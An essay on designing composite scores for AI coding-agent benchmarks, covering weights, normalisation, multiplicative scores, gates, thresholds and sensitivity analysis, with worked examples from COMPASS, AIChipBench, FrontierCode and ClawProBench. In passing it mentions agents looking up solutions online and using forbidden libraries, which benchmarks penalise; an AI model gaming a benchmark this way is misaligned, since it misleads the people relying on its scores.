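O4-Mini-High leads Gemini on the plain average. It is ahead by 1.8 points on correctness and 7.6 on efficiency, but behind by 4.0 on quality. If correctness and efficiency share the remaining weight equally, its average lead on them is 4.7 points, so Gemini overtakes it only when quality has more than 4.7/(4.7 + 4.0), or about 54%, of the weight.

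Standardising the scores across the three models puts Gemini well ahead. The standard deviations are 10.6 for correctness, 25.6 for efficiency and 1.7 for quality, so dividing by them makes one point of quality count as much as about 6 points of correctness or 15 of efficiency, a trade-off few buyers would accept.

Three models are also far too few to estimate a spread. Claude Opus 4 is so far behind the others on correctness and efficiency that it almost determines both standard deviations by itself. The spread in quality depends heavily on four of the 50 problems, on which O4-Mini-High averaged about 46 for quality while getting full marks for correctness and efficiency. Without those four, its average quality per problem would be about 92, less than 2 points behind Gemini's. Adding a fourth model with average correctness and efficiency but a quality score of 70 would put O4-Mini-High back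 in front.

Using the spread among individual solutions would be steadier, and Gemini would still lead. But much of that spread comes from differences between problems and between attempts at the same problem, so it is a strange basis for deciding how much a difference between models should count.

Paruolo and colleagues would treat the low effective weight of quality as a mistake if the designers had meant the three components to be equally important. By their method, quality would need a nominal weight of about 76% for all three to have the same influence over the scores of individual solutions. But if the weights are exchange rates that a buyer has agreed to, nothing needs correcting, because cleanliness shouldn't decide which model to buy when they all write about equally clean code.

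It is harder to tell whether the code is about equally clean or CodeScene's scale compresses large differences into a few points. CodeScene flagged 2.05 problems per solution for O4-Mini-High and 1.87 for Gemini, or about one extra problem in every six solutions. The variances can't show whether avoiding that extra problem is worth 4 points of test results, but someone who maintains such code could judge that.

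### Distinct components don't justify equal weights

Meaden and colleagues support their three-part score with correlations and a principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combinations that account for the most variance. Correctness and efficiency correlate at 0.655, while quality correlates at 0.089 with correctness and 0.022 with efficiency. The first principal component combines correctness and efficiency and accounts for 55.4% of the variance. The second is almost entirely quality and accounts for 33.1%. Meaden and colleagues conclude that the three parts capture different aspects of performance and should be kept separate.

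That is a fair reason to publish three scores, but it doesn't justify giving each a third of the weight. A column of random numbers would pass the same test, because it would be almost uncorrelated with the other scores, have a principal component almost to itself and account for about a third of the variance.

Quality would get a third because the analysis evidently used standardised scores, which all have a variance of 1. We can infer this because the published shares match the correlation table. The composite uses raw scores, and quality accounts for only about 3% of the sum of their three variances. The analysis therefore couldn't reveal the composite's main problem, which is that quality hardly varies.

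The correlations also describe variation among a single model's solutions rather than differences between the models that the leaderboard ranks. Correctness and quality correlate at 0.359 across Claude Opus 4's solutions and at −0.014 across O4-Mini-High's. We would need scores from many models to find out whether models that solve more problems tend to write cleaner code.

### When simple weights are good enough

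Some statisticians would say that worrying about weights is unnecessary. Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that different positive weights give almost interchangeable totals when there are many positively correlated components. In 1976, Howard Wainer argued that equal weights usually predict an outcome nearly as well as the best weights.

A simple case shows why. Suppose there are k standardised components, every pair correlates at r, and the weights w_i add up to 1. The correlation between the weighted total and an equally weighted total is

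√[ (r + (1 − r)/k) / (r + (1 − r) Σ w_i²) ]

If 20 components correlate with each other at 0.5, tripling the weight of half of them gives a total that correlates at 0.994 with the equally weighted total. If there are only two components and they are uncorrelated, a 75/25 weighting correlates at 0.89 with a 50/50 weighting. COMPASS is closer to the second case. Suppose one designer gives correctness 60% of the weight, another gives quality 60%, and each gives the other two components 20%. The correlations that Meaden and colleagues report imply that the two totals would correlate at only 0.75, even after standardising the components.

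The best-known evidence for simple weights comes from psychology. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon whose teachers had rated them. The predictors were an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. When a regression estimated the weights from half the students, its predictions correlated 0.38 with the ratings of the other half. Standardising the three predictors and weighting them equally gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's judgments correlated 0.19 with the teachers' ratings, though only 23 of the students had comparable committee ratings.

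Equal weights did better because regression weights are unstable in small samples. Dawes estimates that regression weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor to match equal weights. He also thinks people are much better at choosing what to look at than at combining the information. In one study he cites, doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict survival, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

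Dawes's argument for equal weights depends on conditions that a coding composite may not meet. The predictors have to be good, and we have to know whether a higher value of each is better or worse. Passing more tests is better, but more comments or shorter functions may not be. A poor predictor with a third of the weight makes the composite considerably worse. Dawes also standardised his predictors before weighting them equally. COMPASS doesn't, so its equal weights are not the kind he defends. If it had standardised its scores, Gemini would have ranked first.

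Dawes's argument also requires an outcome to predict. He allows for one that nobody can measure yet, such as how a student's career will turn out, as long as people know roughly whether each predictor goes with better or worse outcomes. A designer who wants to predict whether maintainers will accept an agent's code can therefore use his argument before collecting any data. But a score that represents how much speed a buyer would give up for readability doesn't predict anything, so equal weights would be a claim about the buyer's preferences, which may be false.

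A broad index of many benchmarks is easier to defend. The nine benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index probably correlate well across models, since stronger models tend to do better on most of them. If so, moderate changes to the weights would change the overall ranking little, though two models a point apart could still swap places.

### What other methods assume

| Method | Weights depend on | Assumption |
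|---|---|---|
| Regression | How well the components predict an outcome | The outcome is what the score is for, and there are enough cases |
| First principal component | What the components have in common | Whatever they share is what matters |
| CRITIC | Spread and lack of correlation | A component matters more if it varies a lot and resembles no other |
| Expert allocation | Points that experts hand out | The experts are thinking of exchange rates |
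| Benefit of the doubt | Each system's own strengths | Any set of weights is acceptable |
| User's choice | The reader | Readers know what they would trade |

Regression is the natural way to set weights when the score is supposed to predict something. CodeBLEU, from 2020, is an early coding example of judging weights by an outcome. It adds up four measures, two of overlapping text, one of similar syntax and one of similar data flow, each with a default weight of 0.25. The CodeBLEU paper also tried other weights and found that the totals correlated better with people's ratings when syntax and data flow counted for more. Weights chosen this way inherit any flaws in the ratings. By Dawes's rule, a composite with three components would need results from 45 to 60 systems, and few coding benchmarks have that many. A regression also can't reliably estimate the weight of a component on which the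 systems barely differ.

Principal components can set the weights without an outcome, but the weights then have nothing to do with what anyone wants. For COMPASS, weights proportional to the first component would be 46% for correctness, 46% for efficiency and 8% for quality. Quality would get little weight only because it is unrelated to the other two. Paruolo and colleagues say that such weights are hard to interpret, and that the OECD replaced them with a simpler method in its index of product market regulation.

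CRITIC does nearly the opposite and rewards a component for being unlike the others. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, use it to rate 158 AI benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how widely the reports on capable models use them. For each component j, they calculate

c_j = σ_j Σ (1 − r_jk)

where σ_j is its standard deviation after min-max rescaling and r_jk is its correlation with component k. The weight is c_j divided by the sum of all the c's. This gives 32.6%, 35.7% and 31.6%, which is close to equal.

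Zhu and colleagues describe CRITIC as objective. Their results only partly support their claim that it makes the ranking consistently more stable than equal weights do. When they added the largest amount of random noise to the scores, the new ranking correlated 0.858 with the original under CRITIC and 0.843 under equal weights. But when they removed 60% of the models, the correlation was slightly higher under equal weights (0.930) than under CRITIC (0.926).

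A stable ranking can still be a bad one. If someone added a column of random numbers between 0 and 100 to COMPASS and kept the existing scales, CRITIC would give it 32% of the weight, more than the 24% for correctness.

The index also depends heavily on judgment. Zhu and colleagues chose by hand to base the component for remaining room 80% on current scores and 20% on a 30-day projection. They also decided how large a gap between two models must be to count as a real difference. Raising that threshold from 2% to 5% of the range of scores increases the weight of the first component from 33% to 39%. As an outside check, they show that benchmarks widely considered obsolete score lower than ones still in use. They rightly call this face validity (the results look plausible) rather than validation against an independent measure of health.

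When designers ask experts, they often give each one 100 points to divide among the components. The experts are likely to answer with how important each component is, but the designer then uses their answers as exchange rates, so it is better to ask about trade-offs. Experts can also rate whole cases, and a regression then estimates the weights implied by their ratings. Dawes calls this bootstrapping. In most of the studies he reviews, the resulting formula predicted outcomes better than the experts did, apparently because it applied their own policy more consistently. Maintainers could rate a few dozen programs for this purpose. The weights would describe those maintainers, so a designer should check whether a second group gives similar ones.

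Many designers of coding benchmarks set the weights by their own judgment. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests three models on writing programs with PETSc, a library for large scientific computations. It weights correctness at 0.35, use of the library's conventions at 0.20, and performance, code quality and choice of algorithm at 0.15 each. The first two get the most weight because failure in either can make scientific code unusable. That is a reason to reject code that fails in either, but it doesn't explain why 1 point of correctness should offset 2.3 points of code quality.

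In practice the weights matter less than the conditions a program must meet before it gets any score at all. Programs that don't compile or run get zero, which happened in 25 of 54 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 39.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.9 and GPT-5.2 32.6. If we count only the attempts that passed, the averages are about 59, 78 and 73. Claude came first because it passed 12 of its 18 attempts, against 9 for Gemini and 8 for GPT-5.2. (Its passes include three on a hard problem that Gemini never passed, so the second set of averages is a little unfair to it.)

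The PETSc score also has weights that change from program to program. Within each category, Zhang and colleagues weight every grade by a confidence value, and for most of the quality grades a language model supplies both the grade and the confidence value. Suppose the model gives a program 0.9 for readability, 0.9 for style and 0.5 for documentation. With equal confidence values, the category score is 0.77. If the confidence value for documentation is half as large as the others, the score rises to 0.82. A program therefore scores higher when the model assigns less confidence to its lowest grade.

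Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting, which some country indices use, gives each system the weights that make it look best compared with the others, so nobody can complain that the weights were stacked against them. On COMPASS, O4-Mini-High would get a perfect score with all the weight on correctness, and Gemini would get one with all the weight on quality. Claude Opus 4, also weighted entirely on quality, would get 92.3/93.2, or 0.99, despite failing nearly two thirds of the efficiency tests. Designers who use the method usually limit how far the weights can move, and must then justify the limits.

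The remaining option is to let readers set the weights. Zhang and colleagues allow this and publish the category scores too. Readers may have no better idea of their exchange rates than the designer has, but they at least know what they want the code for. The designer can help by working out where the answer changes. For COMPASS, O4-Mini-High beats Gemini whenever

1.8 × weight of correctness + 7.6 × weight of efficiency > 4.0 × weight of quality

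Someone who writes small scripts and doesn't care about efficiency would switch to Gemini once quality had more than 31% of the weight. Someone who cares only about efficiency and quality would switch at 66%.

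## Choose between adding, multiplying and gating

In a weighted sum, an agent can make up for a bad result on one component by doing well enough on another, which is called compensation. A designer who wants less compensation can multiply the components, so that a very low one pulls the whole score down. The other option is a gate, which sets the score to zero when the work fails a condition.

Suppose an agent scores c on correctness and q on quality, both out of 100. If the two have equal weights in a sum, one point of c always offsets one point of q. In a product, small changes dc and dq alter the total by

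q dc + c dq

which is zero when dq = −(q/c) dc. One point of c is therefore worth q/c points of q, and this rate changes with the agent's own results. At 50 on both components, it is one for one. At 90 on correctness and 10 on quality, a rise in quality from 10 to 11 offsets a fall in correctness from 90 to about 82, because both products are about 900. Few buyers would accept eight more points of failed tests in return for one point of readability. Multiplying protects whichever component is lowest, even if it is the one that users care about least.

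The geometric mean, here the square root of the product, ranks agents in the same order as the product and implies the same exchange rates. A designer can still weight the components by giving them different exponents. With c²q, for example, one point of c is worth 2q/c points of q.

### The Human Development Index and the price of a year of life

The best-known switch from adding to multiplying happened in the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes. The index combines life expectancy, education and income per person, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It was the arithmetic mean of the three until the *Human Development Report 2010* replaced that with the geometric mean. Under the old formula, a country could offset poor health with high income at the same rate however poor its health became, and UNDP wanted to end this perfect substitution.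 UNDP also liked that a 1% fall in any rescaled component now lowers the index by the same amount.

Martin Ravallion, the critic of mashup indices, worked out the exchange rates in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). The calculation is short. The 2010 formula rescales life expectancy L as (L − 20)/63.2 and income Y as ln(Y/163)/6.50, where $163 is the minimum income. The extra income that offsets the loss of one year of life is then about

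Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

If the index were still an arithmetic mean of the same components, the answer would be 6.50 × Y/63.2, or about 10% of income in every country. Using the figures in the 2010 report:

| | Zimbabwe | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $176 | $58,810 |
| Life expectancy | 47 | 81 |
| Value of a year of life, arithmetic mean | $18 | $6,047 |
| Value of a year of life, geometric mean | $0.50 | $5,677 |

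So Zimbabwe could lose a year of life expectancy and make up for it with 0.3% income growth. Ravallion argued that a country with a collapsing health system could still move up the index with a little economic growth, and that most readers would never notice. He also thought the new formula valued schooling far too highly compared with its economic returns.

Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who worked on the 2010 report, replied to an earlier version of the paper in *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques* (2011). They argued that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, so its exchange rates are not prices anyone puts on a life. In their view, a low dollar figure in a poor country means a dollar expands capabilities much more there than in a rich one.

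This reply works better for the logarithm than for the multiplication. The logarithm already builds in the idea that a dollar does more for poor people. Combined with an arithmetic mean, it makes a year of life worth over 300 times as many dollars in Norway as in Zimbabwe. The geometric mean raises that ratio to more than 11,000, because multiplying gives very large weight to gains in a component near zero. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the minimum that its rescaled value was only 0.012.

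Ravallion preferred an index, based on work by Satya Chakravarty, that raises each component to a power below 1 and adds the results. With square roots, the year of life in Zimbabwe would be worth about $3. Lowering the minimum income has a similar effect. UNDP lowered it to $100 in the 2011 report, which on the 2010 figures would have raised the value from $0.50 to about $3.70.

The minimum matters just as much in a coding score that multiplies its components. If a designer rescales quality so that the worst model in the pool gets 0, that model's overall score is 0 even if it passes every test. A component should therefore be 0 only when the work is worthless, and the worst observed result is rarely that bad.

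### AIChipBench and the choice of winner

In *AIChipBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) multiplied two success rates. They had four coding agents write hardware designs for chips that run language models. On the twelve-task correctness track, a design counts only if it passes every check, including tests the agent never saw. On the optimisation track, the agent starts from a correct design and has to make it at least 5% faster with at most 2% more logic units, without breaking it. The score is 100 × c × q, where c is the average success rate on the first track and q is the average on the second.

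Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had an average success rate of 52.2% across the twelve correctness tasks and 47.9% across the four optimisation tasks. OpenAI's Sol 5.6 managed 62.4% and 39.3%. The first three rows below are from Wang and colleagues, and the last two apply other possible rules to the same results:

| Rule | Fable 5.1 | Sol 5.6 | Astra 6 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 25.0 | 24.5 | 16.8 | 16.5 |
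| Mean of the two tracks | 50.1 | 50.8 | 42.2 | 43.0 |
| All sixteen tasks equally (75% correctness) | 51.1 | 56.6 | 47.3 | 50.1 |
| 80% correctness, 20% optimisation | 51.3 | 57.8 | 48.3 | 51.5 |
| Lower of the two tracks | 47.9 | 39.3 | 32.0 | 28.9 |

Sol leads under the mean of the two track scores, and Fable leads under their product. Sol is 10.2 points ahead on correctness and 8.6 points behind on optimisation, so it leads under a weighted mean if correctness gets more than 8.6/(10.2 + 8.6), or about 46%, of the weight. The product also weights the tracks, by giving them equal exponents. Sol would lead under the product too if correctness had more than about 53% of the total exponent.

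The exchange rates explain the difference. Under the product, a point of correctness is worth 0.92 points of optimisation for Fable but only 0.63 for Sol, while under the mean it is worth 1 for everyone. Sol's large lead on its better track therefore adds less to its score under the product than under the mean.

Wang and colleagues multiply the two tracks' success rates because they want designs that are both correct and efficient, and a product is high only when both rates are. They note that the product equals the chance that an agent succeeds on one randomly drawn task from each track, if the two successes are independent. Few composites have such a clear meaning. But the chance that an agent builds a correct design and then speeds up that same design may be different. For example, an agent might succeed 90% of the time on each track for easy chips and 10% of the time on each for hard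 ones. If half the chips are easy, its average is 50% on each track and the product is 25%, but it would succeed at both for the same chip 41% of the time, assuming the two successes are independent for any given chip.

This makes little difference here. Four chip designs appear in both tracks, counting only the correctness tasks in which the agent adapts a supplied design. Multiplying each agent's two rates for each chip and then averaging the products gives Fable 31.9 and Sol 31.1, while multiplying the average rates gives 31.3 and 30.6. This check can't rule out dependence within a single chip, because agents never had to optimise designs they had built themselves.

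The data don't show whether Sol or Fable is better. The 95% interval for Sol's score minus Fable's runs from −5.1 to 4.0, and Fable came first in 58% of the resampled data sets. The gap of about 8 points between this pair and the other two agents, Astra 6 and Opus 5.5, is much more secure. Wang and colleagues report that Sol and Fable both stay ahead under all three definitions they tried that include both tracks. However, with the 80/20 weights that ProjDevBench uses for tests and review, Opus would score slightly higher than Fable, which has the lowest correctness rate of the four. Sol's place in the top two is therefore more robust than Fable's.

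### Penalties for unbalanced results

The Italian statisticians Matteo Mazziotta and Adriano Pareto proposed a milder penalty for uneven results. They take the arithmetic mean M of a system's components and subtract S²/M, where S is their standard deviation. A system with equal components loses nothing. With two components, c and q, M² − S² equals cq, so the penalised score is cq/M, which is the harmonic mean of c and q.

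The penalty takes 0.1 points from Fable and 2.6 from Sol when applied to the AIChipBench percentages, leaving Fable ahead by 50.0 to 48.2. But Mazziotta and Pareto first standardise each component to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 across the systems. Fable's results are then 90.8 and 114.8, and Sol's are 115.3 and 103.1. Fable now has the larger penalty, and Sol leads by 108.9 to 101.4.

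The two versions give different answers about which agent is lopsided. Sol's success rates are further apart, but Fable ranks last on one track and first on the other. Optimisation is harder for all four agents, so without standardising, the formula treats an agent as unbalanced for being worse at the harder task. But four agents are too few to establish what a normal result is. Before choosing a penalty, the designer has to decide what a balanced agent would look like, which is difficult when the components measure different things.

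### How FrontierCode's gate works

A gate rules out compensation completely. In a formula, it is a factor that equals 1 if the work meets a condition and 0 if it doesn't. AIChipBench multiplies five such factors to decide whether a design is accepted, and most coding benchmarks use at least one, since a program that fails its tests scores zero.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, combines a gate with a weighted sum in its FrontierCode benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version with 150 tasks, written with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers set criteria for each task and label some of them blockers, which means they would not merge code that fails them. The other criteria cover qualities such as style and readability. A solution that passes every blocker scores the weighted share of criteria it meets,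 and any other solution scores zero.

The average score is then exactly

score = pass rate × average quality of the solutions that pass

This doesn't require assuming independence, unlike the interpretation of the AIChipBench product, because each solution's scores are multiplied separately. An agent that passes 20% of the time with an average quality of 0.9 scores 0.18, and so does one that passes 30% of the time with an average quality of 0.6. Someone who wants to merge code without editing it might prefer the first agent, but a maintainer willing to tidy up would get 50% more usable patches from the second.

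If designers average each component across programs before multiplying, they lose information about whether the same programs score well on both. Suppose half of one agent's programs are correct and readable, and the rest are neither. Half of a second agent's programs are correct but unreadable, and the rest are readable but wrong. Both agents average 0.5 on each component, so multiplying the averages gives each agent 0.25. Multiplying the two scores for each program and then averaging gives the first agent 0.5 and the second 0. Multiplying first is usually better when both components describe the same program.

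FrontierCode reports the pass rate as well as the score, so readers can divide the score by the pass rate to get the average quality of passing solutions. In a post on X, Cognition reported that Sonnet 5 had a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% on the full set of tasks, which implies an average quality of 0.93. If other models are similar, quality can't add much to the differences between them, because it could rise by only 0.07. If the blockers also carry weight in the rubric, every passing solution gets those points automatically, which may explain part of the high average.

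Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October with larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. The published comparison covers eight models, each at its best setting for reasoning effort:

| Model | Version 2.0 (%) | Version 1.1 (%) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
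| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 10.7 points to 27.8, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Extra blockers alone probably didn't cause this. As a rough check, treat the old scores as pass rates and suppose that all blockers are equally hard and independent. Adding 43% more blockers would then raise each pass rate to the power of 1.43, which takes Opus 5.5 to 42% and Kimi K3 to 31%. Opus scored a little higher than that, and Kimi scored far lower. The new tasks and the kind of blockers must therefore also matter. One likely cause is that, according to Cognition, more of the criteria now check whether the agent handled things the instructions only implied, such as fixing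 the same bug in a second place.

### When a gate is justified

A gate makes sense when no result on the other components could make up for failure on one component. The obvious example is code that doesn't compile, because its readability is useless. In less obvious cases, a benchmark designer can ask users whether they would accept the failure if everything else were perfect. If some would, they are willing to trade it off, even if only for very good results elsewhere, and a large weight describes their preferences better than a gate does.

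One of FrontierCode's examples is a borderline case for gating. The task is to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but a blocker requires the function for the whole message, so the patch gets zero. Lu, Pan and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a later change to LOG_WARNING could send the two parts of the message to different places. A maintainer might well send the patch back for that reason, so the zero fits a score that claims to measure whether code is ready to merge, but it would be misleading in a score for whether programs work.

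Gates can also keep invalid runs from earning credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that version 1.1 gives zero to any run flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution. Subtracting a few points would make little sense, since a copied answer is almost no evidence of what the agent can do.

A grading error lowers the score much more in a gate than in a sum. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and each wrongly fails 2% of good solutions, independently of the others. In a sum, these errors lower a perfect solution's score by an average of 2 points out of 100. If all ten criteria are blockers, 18% of perfect solutions get zero, and with fourteen blockers, 25% do. A criterion therefore has to be more accurate if it is used as a blocker.

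FrontierCode checks each task for such errors before releasing it. The task's creator writes a valid solution that differs from the official one, to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it, and a deliberately wrong or incomplete one, to see whether the rubric wrongly accepts it. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check using designs with known defects. Their full set of tests caught 43 of 48 defects and accepted every correct design, while the tests visible to the agents caught only 3 of the 48. Passing the gate still did not guarantee a correct design. When they tested 69 accepted designs on new data, 45 made at least one error within the run length that the original tests had required.

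A gate also gives little information when almost every attempt fails it. In the first version of FrontierCode, Kimi K2.6 scored 3.8% on the 50 hardest tasks. Each model had five tries per task, so this is equivalent to about ten perfect solutions out of 250. A few lucky passes could change this score by a third, and it can't distinguish a model that narrowly failed one blocker on most tasks from one that wrote nothing useful.

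### What a misplaced threshold does

Some conditions have a natural cut-off, such as whether the code compiles. For others, the designer must choose a cut-off on a continuous scale, as AIChipBench does with its minimum speed gain of 5%. Suppose one agent always makes a design 6% faster, while another makes it 20% faster half the time and achieves nothing otherwise. With a threshold of 5%, the first agent scores 100% and the second 50%. Raising the threshold to 7% reduces the first agent's score to 0 and leaves the second's at 50%, which reverses their ranking. Average gain also ranks the second agent higher, at 10% compared with 6% for the first.

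Near the threshold, a small measurement error can decide whether a design gets full credit or none. If the error in a measured gain has a standard deviation of one percentage point, a design with a true gain of 5.5% will fail the 5% threshold about 31% of the time. Wang and colleagues, for example, originally judged speed at a fixed target clock rate, before laying the designs out on a chip. When they did the layout and used the clock rate each design actually achieved, 107 of the 1,536 verdicts changed, with 74 designs no longer counting as improved and 33 others now qualifying. Fable lost more than any other agent, and Sol took the lead by 23.7 to 22.8.

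The thresholds also discard information. In the optimisation track, 571 attempts ended without a correct design and another 396 produced a correct design that missed the speed or size requirement, yet all of them score zero. A design that ran 30% faster but needed 3% more logic units would also score zero, though many engineers would welcome it.

A threshold is easier to defend if something outside the benchmark sets it. If a payment system has to answer within 200 milliseconds, a program that takes 210 has failed. Without an external requirement like this, the designer can replace the cut-off with a ramp, for example by giving no credit for a gain below 2%, full credit above 8%, and credit that rises linearly in between. A 5.5% gain then earns about 58% of the credit, and an error of one percentage point in measuring the gain changes the credit by only about 17 percentage points. The ends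 of the ramp are still arbitrary, but moving them slightly no longer turns full credit into none.

In ProjDevBench, an agent that used a forbidden library can still score 80 or more, which is a good argument for a gate. But the language model that checks for violations disagrees with people often enough that an automatic zero would probably penalize many programs that followed the rules. The designers could have the model flag suspected violations and give a zero only after a person confirms them. People would then need to read only the flagged programs, although violations that the model missed would still go unpenalized.

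## Test how far the ranking depends on the choices

A published ranking depends on many decisions about components, scales, weights and gates, and a careful designer could have made some of them differently. The designer can test how much these decisions matter by changing them and recalculating the ranking, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. Wang and colleagues did a small version of this when they tried other definitions of the AIChipBench score. Recalculating takes little compute because the agents don't have to run again.

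### Recalculating the ranking thousands of times

A thorough analysis has six steps:

1. List the options that the designer would be willing to defend in public. An option that nobody would use only makes the ranking look more fragile than it is.
2. Draw a few thousand sets of weights at random.
3. For each set, pick one of the listed normalisations and combination rules.
4. Resample the tasks. If the benchmark has 50 tasks, draw 50 with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and use the same draw for every model.
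5. Recalculate every model's total and rank.
6. Report the range of ranks that each model occupies in, say, 90% of the recalculations, and which choice moved the ranks most.

The weights in step 2 usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. For three weights, a program draws three numbers from a gamma distribution with shape α and divides each by their sum. If α is 1, every set of weights is equally likely. A larger α keeps the weights closer to equal, while a smaller one tends to put most of the weight on one or two components. Each of the three weights averages a third, with a standard deviation of 0.24 when α is 1 and 0.08 when α is 10. A designer can also centre the draws on unequal weights by giving each component its own α. For ProjDevBench, an α of 12 for execution and 3 for the other component would give execution an average weight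 of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

COMPASS has only three components, so we can calculate how often each of its two best models leads. With α at 1, the results are:

| Scores | Combination | O4-Mini-High leads | Gemini 2.5 Pro leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, out of 100 | Weighted sum | 76% | 24% |
| As published, out of 100 | Weighted geometric mean | 76% | 24% |
| Min-max across the three models | Weighted sum | 18% | 82% |
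| Standardised across the three models | Weighted sum | 17% | 83% |

Adding the scores instead of multiplying them makes almost no difference here, but the choice of normalisation changes which model usually wins. A designer who thinks three models are too few to set a scale would drop the last two rows at step 1, and the remaining rows favour O4-Mini-High. Under the weighted sum of published scores, O4-Mini-High can finish first, second or third, though it is third in only 0.6% of the weightings. Gemini is always first or second, and Claude Opus 4 is never first.

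These percentages are shares of weightings, not probabilities that a model is better. They depend on α, and if α is 10, Gemini leads in about 2% of weightings instead of 24%. The designer should therefore choose α to reflect how much the score's users disagree about the weights, and report the value chosen.

Resampling the tasks tests a different choice, which problems to include. Four of the 50 COMPASS problems account for much of O4-Mini-High's deficit on quality. About 23% of resamples would include two or fewer of them (counting repeats), and about 21% would include six or more, so the size of that deficit depends a good deal on which problems the designers picked. This step is also worth running separately, because more tasks would reduce this uncertainty but wouldn't settle a disagreement about weights.

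### Orders that hold under every weighting

Gemini scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on all three COMPASS components, so it has the higher total under any positive weights. A designer can find all such pairs by comparing the component scores, without sampling any weights.

Other pairs keep their order only for some weights. Seth, Foster and McGillivray (2021), in *Weighting and comparison robustness with composite indicators*, call a comparison robust if the leader does not fall behind under any weights in a stated range. Only the corners of the range need checking, because the gap between two weighted sums is linear in the weights and is therefore smallest at a corner.

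Suppose that each of the three weights must lie between 1/6 and 1/2. The corners are then the six ways of assigning 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to the components. O4-Mini-High is ahead of Gemini by 1.8 on correctness and 7.6 on efficiency, and behind by 4.0 on quality, so its worst corner gives quality a half and correctness a third:

1.8/3 + 7.6/6 − 4.0/2 = −0.13

Its lead narrowly fails the test. If no weight may exceed 2/5, the corners are the three ways of assigning 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. The smallest lead is then 0.64, so the comparison is robust.

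When the weight limits differ between components, a single set of weights can test whether the leader always stays ahead of a given rival. Every component starts at its minimum weight. The spare weight then goes to the component on which the leader does worst relative to that rival, up to that component's maximum, then to the next worst, and so on. If the leader is still ahead with these weights, it is ahead throughout the range. The same test works for a weighted geometric mean if it uses the logarithms of the scores.

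Country indices give some idea of how often a ranking holds when the weights change. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 70% of country pairs in the Human Development Index kept their order under every weighting in 1998 and 2004. Among the top ten countries in 2014, though, only 7 of the 45 pairs did. A coding leaderboard will probably have the same problem among its leading agents, which most readers look at first, because their scores are close together.

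Seth and colleagues also tested changes over time, for 123 countries over six periods, letting each weight vary between 0.1 and 0.75. Under the arithmetic mean, 581 of 678 increases in the index were robust, but only 7 of 60 decreases were. This is probably because countries that improve tend to improve on every component, while a decline often comes from a fall in one component that outweighs gains in the others. A developer comparing two versions of an agent could use the same test to tell a general improvement from a trade-off.

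### ClawProBench, from one trial to a leaderboard

Xiao (2026), in *ClawProBench*, published both a complicated composite and several tests of its sensitivity. The benchmark, from August 2026, covers general computer work rather than just programming. Its main set has 102 tasks for OpenClaw, a harness through which a model can use files, a browser, memory, messages and scheduled jobs. The score for one trial is

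S = G(0.65C + 0.35P)(1 − E)

C is the share of correctness points the agent earned. P is a score for the agent's process, for example whether it consulted the required evidence before acting. E is a penalty for unnecessary tool calls, normally capped at 0.30. The safety factor G is 1 if there are no safety failures, 0.7 for a minor failure, 0.2 for one major failure, and 0 for a critical failure or several major ones.

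Take an agent with C = 0.8 and P = 0.9 that commits one minor safety failure and loses 10% for extra tool calls:

S = 0.7 × (0.52 + 0.315) × 0.9 = 0.53

Without the safety failure, it would have scored 0.75. Xiao describes G as non-compensatory, but that is strictly true only when G is 0. An otherwise perfect trial with one major failure scores 0.2, while an agent that follows every required step and gets nothing right scores 0.35.

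Each agent tries every task three times, and the benchmark averages the three scores. It then combines the task scores within each of six dimensions, multiplying each task's own weight by 1, 2, 4 or 8 according to its difficulty. Planning and tool use each make up 20% of the total, while safety, recovery from errors, synthesis and handling of constraints each make up 15%. In a separate set of 68 tasks, 17 concern safety and 6 concern recovery. Because these two dimensions have equal weight, a recovery task counts almost three times as much as a safety task with the same task weight and difficulty.

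The public leaderboard combines this average with two measures of success over repeated trials. It raises the average to the power 0.40 and the two measures to the powers 0.45 and 0.15, then multiplies the three results. In a table of nine models, GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.1 by 0.003 on the average score but by 0.050 on the leaderboard score, because it succeeded more consistently.

Xiao compared the ranking by the six-dimension total with several alternatives:

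| Alternative | Models or configurations | Rank correlation | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50C + 0.50P | 39 | 0.964 | 14 places |
| 0.80C + 0.20P | 39 | 0.978 | 10 places |
| Same trial formula, plain average over trials | 60 | 0.947 | 24 places |
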